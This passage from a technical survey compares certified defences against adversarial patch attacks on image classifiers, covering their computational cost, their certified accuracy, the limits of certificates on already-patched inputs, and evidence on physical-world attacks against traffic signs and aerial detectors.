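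The formula also shows that fewer masks have to be larger, because masks that start further apart must each extend further to leave no gap for the patch. To cover a 32×32 patch with four masks, PatchCleanser needs them to be 128×128 pixels. On ImageNet, using four masks reduced the time per image from 672 to 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%. Clean accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 82.7%. The gain from adding masks levelled off as their number approached 36.

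Without a defence, the same transformer took 17 milliseconds per image. The 36-mask defence was about 40 times slower, because on clean images the algorithm usually stops after the first round of 36 classifications. Certifying an image takes up to 666 classifications, but the defender only needs to do this on labelled test images before deploying the classifier. Even so, Saxena and colleagues certified only 2,000 of their 12,630 test images, which took about 1.3 million classifications per network.

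With interval bounds, nearly all the computation goes into training the network and checking every placement before the classifier is in use. Labeling an image then takes only one ordinary pass through the network.

### Masking features instead of pixels

Minority Reports repeats most of its computation. Two neighbouring masks leave nearly the same pixels visible, but the network processes each masked copy of the image from the beginning. PatchGuard++ avoids this by running most of the network once and masking the resulting features.

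Xiang and Mittal limit how many features the patch can affect by using a BagNet, as in PatchGuard, but with regions of 33×33 pixels instead of 17×17. If neighbouring regions again start eight pixels apart, a 5×5 patch on an enlarged CIFAR-10 image can affect at most eight features along each axis, instead of six. A mask covering 8×8 features can therefore remove every feature the patch changed. Only the final step, which combines the remaining features into class scores, has to run again for each mask position.

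Xiang and Mittal put the cost of Minority Reports at 100 times that of their method. They report these results on CIFAR-10 for different values of the confidence threshold τ:

| τ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| 0.7 | 82.5% | 71.7% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% | 74.3% |
| 0.5 | 78.0% | 76.3% |

At its low τ setting, Minority Reports was slightly better than PatchGuard++ on both measures, with 78.8% clean and 77.6% certified accuracy. PatchGuard++ therefore loses little certified accuracy while using far less computation. But at every setting its clean accuracy is well below the 92.4% that Minority Reports reaches at high τ, probably because each feature depends on too small a part of the image.

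To reduce the number of masks, ScaleCert keeps only the most active 10–20% of positions in an early layer of the network, then tests only masks that overlap pixels those positions depend on. Skipping the other masks is safe because covering pixels that no remaining position depends on doesn't change the prediction. ScaleCert also merges masks that overlap heavily, which leaves fewer than 100.

With 25 to 64 masks, ScaleCert took 219 to 508 milliseconds per ImageNet image, at least 95 times faster than the estimate for Minority Reports. Han and colleagues report 60.4% certified accuracy and 62.8% clean accuracy for patches covering 1% of the image, and 55.4% certified and 58.5% clean accuracy for patches covering 2%. On CIFAR-10, ScaleCert certified 75.3% of images, compared with 78.1% for Han and colleagues' own version of Minority Reports.

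But ScaleCert's guarantee may have gaps. Zhou and colleagues classify it as non-deterministic. The main alarm rule looks for a 3×3 block of masks that all give the same new label. As in Minority Reports, a patch near the image edge may not produce such a block, and merging masks could remove the block for patches elsewhere.

### Choosing how much of the network to repeat

*PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lets the defender choose where in the network to apply the masks. The layers before that point run once, and each of their features depends on only part of the image. The layers after it run again for every mask and can combine information from the whole image. Masking later saves time but loses some accuracy.

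In the fastest version, the early layers split a 224×224 image into seven 32-pixel-wide strips and exchange information only within each strip. A 32×32 patch can touch two neighbouring strips, so a mask has to remove both. The table shows results on ImageNet with a 12-layer vision transformer.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
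| PatchCURE, strips in all 12 layers | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, strips in the first 9 layers | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| PatchCURE, strips in the first 6 layers | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| PatchCURE, masks on the image, strips | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |
| PatchCURE, masks on the image, 32×32 blocks | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
| PatchCleanser | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |

The fastest version certified 44.2% of images at almost the speed of an undefended network. PatchGuard, the best earlier defence with a similar speed, certified 26.0%. Applying the masks earlier added less than four points when they still removed whole strips. Replacing the strips with smaller blocks added another 14 points. The fastest version's large masks therefore seem to cause most of its loss in certified accuracy.

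Xiang and colleagues also built a detector that raises an alarm unless all the masked predictions agree. It certified 64.7% of ImageNet images at 197 images per second. A detector that masked the image itself certified 74.3% but processed only 2.5 images per second. PatchGuard++ certified 49.8% at 151 images per second in the same comparison.

### Running times since 2025

Classifying masked copies still takes up most of the running time in newer masking defences. Zhou and colleagues report that their 2025 detector, HiCert, takes about 155 milliseconds per image with 36 masks and 20 milliseconds with four. HiCert also classifies the whole image, so these settings need 37 and five classifications, and the time is roughly proportional to the number of classifications. HiCert is faster than double-masking partly because it never needs a second round.

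Jacob and colleagues (2025) likewise found that running the network was the main bottleneck in PatchDEMUX, which certifies images with several labels. Their undefended network took a median of 31 milliseconds per image. The defence can classify each masked copy once and use the prediction for all the labels.

All these times depend on the hardware, the network and how many images it processes at once, so times from different papers are not directly comparable. The number of classifications is a better measure for comparing costs. A defender with several graphics processors can classify the masked copies in parallel, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation. For video, *PatchCleanser* suggests defending only some of the frames, which leaves the others without a certificate.

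## What does a certificate leave unproved once a classifier is in use?

The certified fractions reported so far all come from clean images with known labels. The defender checks how the classifier labels a clean image under every mask, and the proof then covers every patched version of that image. A classifier in use receives images that somebody may already have patched. The defender can't repeat the check on these images because nobody has the clean versions or the true labels.

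In *PatchCleanser*, Chong Xiang and colleagues treat certified accuracy as an estimate of how robust the defence will be in use, and write that they "do not aim to guarantee robustness/correctness for individual images in the wild". If the incoming images resemble the test images, at least the certified share should withstand any allowed patch, within sampling error. But an attacker can choose which object to attack. An average over all traffic signs, for instance, is a poor guide to robustness on speed-limit signs, none of which received a certificate with the small, normally trained network.

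### Why agreement on an incoming image is not enough

If one masked prediction is already wrong on the clean image, a patch can make all the predictions agree on a wrong label, as in the example of the 50 km/h sign. The same can happen on the ten-pixel strip.

Suppose the clean strip shows a cat whose face is in pixels 4 and 5. The classifier predicts "cat" except under mask B, which hides the face and changes the prediction to "dog". The attacker then covers the face with a patch that changes all the other predictions to "dog" too.

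The clean cat strip had no certificate, so the theorem did not cover it. But the user sees only the patched strip, where the labels agree as they would for a real dog.

If the masked predictions all agree and the image contains at most one patch of the allowed size, at least one mask covers that patch, so the agreed label is the one the classifier would have given the clean image under the same mask. That label can still be wrong, because the classifier may misclassify the clean image under some masks, and the attacker can place the patch where those masks cover it.

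Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, raise the same objection to certificates in general, though they mainly consider attackers who change every pixel slightly. A certificate shows that limited changes to an input will not change its label, but an input that has already been attacked and mislabeled can also be certified. They also warn that certificates can help an attacker by showing where an attack cannot succeed, and recommend that only people with trusted access see them. The voting grid of Minority Reports could help an attacker in this way, since each abstention marks a placement where the proof fails. An attacker with full knowledge of the model could compute the grid anyway, so keeping it secret would hinder only attackers who know less.

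Cullen and colleagues respond to the argument that partial protection is better than none by saying that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other safeguards. They offer no experiment to show that people behave this way.

### Certifying an image that may already be patched

Some defences can certify the incoming image itself. Zhou and colleagues credit this idea to *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022), which concerns networks that label every pixel. If an attacker made the incoming image by changing one patch of a clean image, restoring the original pixels also changes only one patch. So if no single patch can change the label of the incoming image, the clean image must have the same label.

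Vote counting can use this argument directly. With 32 bands on a CIFAR-10 image, a 5×5 patch can shift the lead by at most 16 votes. Suppose an incoming image gets 26 votes for "dog" and six for "cat", a lead of 20. If the image contains a patch, removing it would leave "dog" ahead by at least four votes, so "dog" also won on the clean image. But under a strong patch, the right class may still win by too small a lead to prove that it won on the clean image. Even if all 32 bands vote for the right class on the clean image, a patch can cut the lead to 16, which is enough for the proof only if that class wins ties.

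Masking defences can also return a correct answer that they can't certify. Suppose a clean image of a cat passes PatchCleanser's two-mask check, and a patch then makes the network label the whole image "dog". The network still predicts "cat" when a mask covers the patch, so the predictions disagree and the patched image fails the check. PatchCleanser returns "cat" but can't certify that answer. Zhou and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a patch changes the network's label on a certified image.

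Their defence, MRCert, certifies some of these patched images. It assumes that every incoming image is either clean or a clean image with one patch of at most a known size. It chooses a label as follows:

1. If the label of the whole image stays the same under every combination of one or two masks, return it.
2. Otherwise, look for a mask whose label stays the same whichever two masks are added. If there is one, return its label.
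3. Otherwise, look for a pair of masks whose label stays the same whichever two masks are added. If there is one, return its label.
4. Otherwise, return the label of the whole image.

MRCert certifies a label from step 1 if the label also stays the same under every combination of three masks. It certifies a label from step 2 if some mask's label stays the same whichever three masks are added. It does not certify labels from steps 3 and 4.

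To see why the second condition works, suppose that mask M gives "cat" on the incoming image and that adding any three masks still gives "cat". Now consider the clean image, which differs from the incoming one in a single patch, and let N be a mask that covers this patch. The two images are identical under M and N, so the clean image with these masks also gives "cat" whichever two masks are added to them. Step 3 would therefore find "cat" if the algorithm reached it. Steps 1 and 2 cannot return another label first, because any label they return must stay the same when M and N are added, and that combination gives "cat".

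Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 images from each of three datasets and ran MRCert and PatchCURE on the patched versions. The table shows the share that each defence labelled correctly and the share that it also certified.

| Dataset | Patch | MRCert, correct | MRCert, correct and certified | PatchCURE, correct | PatchCURE, correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 16×16 | 62.4% | 44.2% | 67.6% | 12.8% |
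| ImageNet | 32×32 | 49.0% | 24.8% | 62.2% | 0% |
| ImageNette | 16×16 | 97.4% | 93.8% | 98.4% | 42.0% |
| ImageNette | 32×32 | 95.2% | 80.2% | 98.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16×16 | 93.0% | 77.4% | 94.4% | 61.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 82.4% | 46.8% | 91.0% | 0.2% |

PatchCURE certified only images on which the patch had failed to fool the undefended network. Among images on which a 16×16 patch did fool that network, MRCert returned a certified correct label for 35.1% on ImageNet and 41.5% on CIFAR-10, while PatchCURE returned none. But in every test PatchCURE labelled more of the patched images correctly than MRCert did, by up to 13 percentage points.

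These results depend on the attack used. To guarantee that every patched version of a clean image gets a certificate, Zhou and colleagues require the clean image to keep its label under every combination of up to four masks. This is the condition PatchCleanser needs against two patches. On ImageNet, 38.7% of images met this condition for 16×16 patches and 15.6% for 32×32 patches. MRCert also certifies fewer clean images than PatchCURE, 39.5% compared with 53.4% for 32×32 patches.

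An MRCert certificate proves that the returned label is the one MRCert would have given the clean image. That label can be wrong, and MRCert mislabels almost 19% of clean images on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues assume that the network labels the clean image correctly, but MRCert can still return the wrong label when it does. The network labels the whole clean cat strip "cat", but MRCert would return "dog" if mask B gave "dog" whichever masks were added. The patched strip could then receive a certificate for "dog", and the certificate would be valid because the clean strip gets the same wrong label.

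The certificate also has to be computed while the classifier is in use. Zhou and colleagues needed 34 hours on one graphics processor to process the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, or about 2.4 seconds per image. That may be fast enough for sorting photographs, but it is far too slow for a moving car.

### Patches outside the assumed set

In 2024, security researchers reported that patches outside the assumed shape could evade a certified defence, and that the resulting wrong answers could still pass its certification check. The theorem still holds, because it applies only when a single mask covers every altered pixel.

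A certificate's guarantee depends on the assumed set of patches. The defender can't tell from an incoming image whether the attacker kept to one patch of the expected size. MRCert makes the same assumption, so its certificates can't confirm it either. Even if the defender enlarges the set to include more shapes or a second patch, some attacks will still fall outside it.

### From digital squares to physical objects

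The proof covers every possible patch content, so the certificate still holds if printing or photography changes the patch's colours. Changes in the patch's size and shape are a greater concern.

A sticker on a sign that is 16 pixels wide in a photograph taken from 20 metres is 32 pixels wide from 10 metres and 64 from 5. If the classifier receives the whole camera image, a certificate for 32×32 patches stops covering the sticker once the camera is closer than 10 metres. If the system first crops the image to the sign and rescales it, the sticker's share of the image stays roughly constant, and the defender can set the patch size limit as a fraction of the sign. A tilted sticker also needs a larger mask, because a 32-pixel square turned by 45 degrees fits only inside an upright square at least 46 pixels wide.

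The proof also assumes that nothing outside the patch changes. Lens blur, resizing and compression can spread traces of a sticker beyond its edges. A defender can allow for this by certifying against a slightly larger patch.

The certified fraction may also change with the images. Without masked training, PatchCleanser certified more than half of ImageNet photographs but less than 5% of traffic signs. The networks differed, so the type of image may not explain the whole gap, but nobody could have predicted the traffic-sign figure from the ImageNet one. Rain, darkness or an unfamiliar camera could also lower the certified fraction. Saxena and colleagues used only digital patches in their traffic-sign test and left physical stickers to future work.

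### How serious is the threat in practice?

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues in December 2022. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies. They argue that such attacks require a lot of knowledge about the target system, and that an enemy often has cheaper and more effective ways to hide.

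In digital tests, Zhang and colleagues' patches reduced the detection rates of three models almost to zero. The researchers then attached printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. The printed patches disrupted detection only below about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could not resolve the pattern from higher up. The researchers estimate that hiding something from a distant military sensor could require a patch the size of a football field.

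They also calculate that if a patch fools the detector in 99% of frames, the detector would still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so the detections would probably cluster, with longer gaps between clusters.

One of their own experiments weakens the argument about the attacker's knowledge. They attacked a small CIFAR-10 classifier that was 73% accurate before the attack. An attacker with full knowledge of the model reduced its accuracy to 8%, but one who knew neither its design nor its training data still reduced it to 18%. The attack changed every pixel slightly, so the result may not apply to patches.

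RAND's assessment mainly concerns finding objects from the air, and leaves out decoys and attacks that alter the digital data. It offers little evidence about stickers on nearby road signs, where the sticker can fill a much larger part of the image. More recent work suggests that aerial attacks are feasible in some conditions. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) printed patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for car roofs, which cut a detector's confidence to between 20% and 34% of its usual level. Patches placed around the car had worked better in digital tests, but the roof patches worked better outdoors.

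Results from a few camera positions can overstate or understate a patch's effect. *AdvScene* (2026) explains that a patch stays fixed once it is in place, but its effect varies with the camera's path, the distance and the surrounding scene.

The best evidence on road signs comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which tested published sign-hiding attacks on four car models from leading US brands. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. Their overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Yet an attack worked every time against certain functions of some cars. The attackers had no access to the cars' software and used patches designed on other recognition models, so the low average does not show what a better-informed attacker could do.

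One likely reason for the failures is that many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign must then succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas one that fakes a sign needs to succeed only once. A certificate that covers even one reading could therefore defeat an attempt to hide a sign, but it might not prevent a fake one unless it covers every reading.

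### Are certified patch defences in use?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a classification system in regular use that has a certified patch defence. Cullen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that research projects on certification in general had remained at "low levels of technology readiness". They called for shared, audited code and for tests that reflect real applications, including their computing limits.

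Companies take part in the research. Yatsura and several colleagues worked at Bosch's AI research centre, and the PatchCURE paper by Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) has an author from Qualcomm, which makes chips for phones and cars. Neither paper reports a product that uses the defence. Manufacturers rarely publish how their recognition systems work, so one could be using such a defence without saying so.
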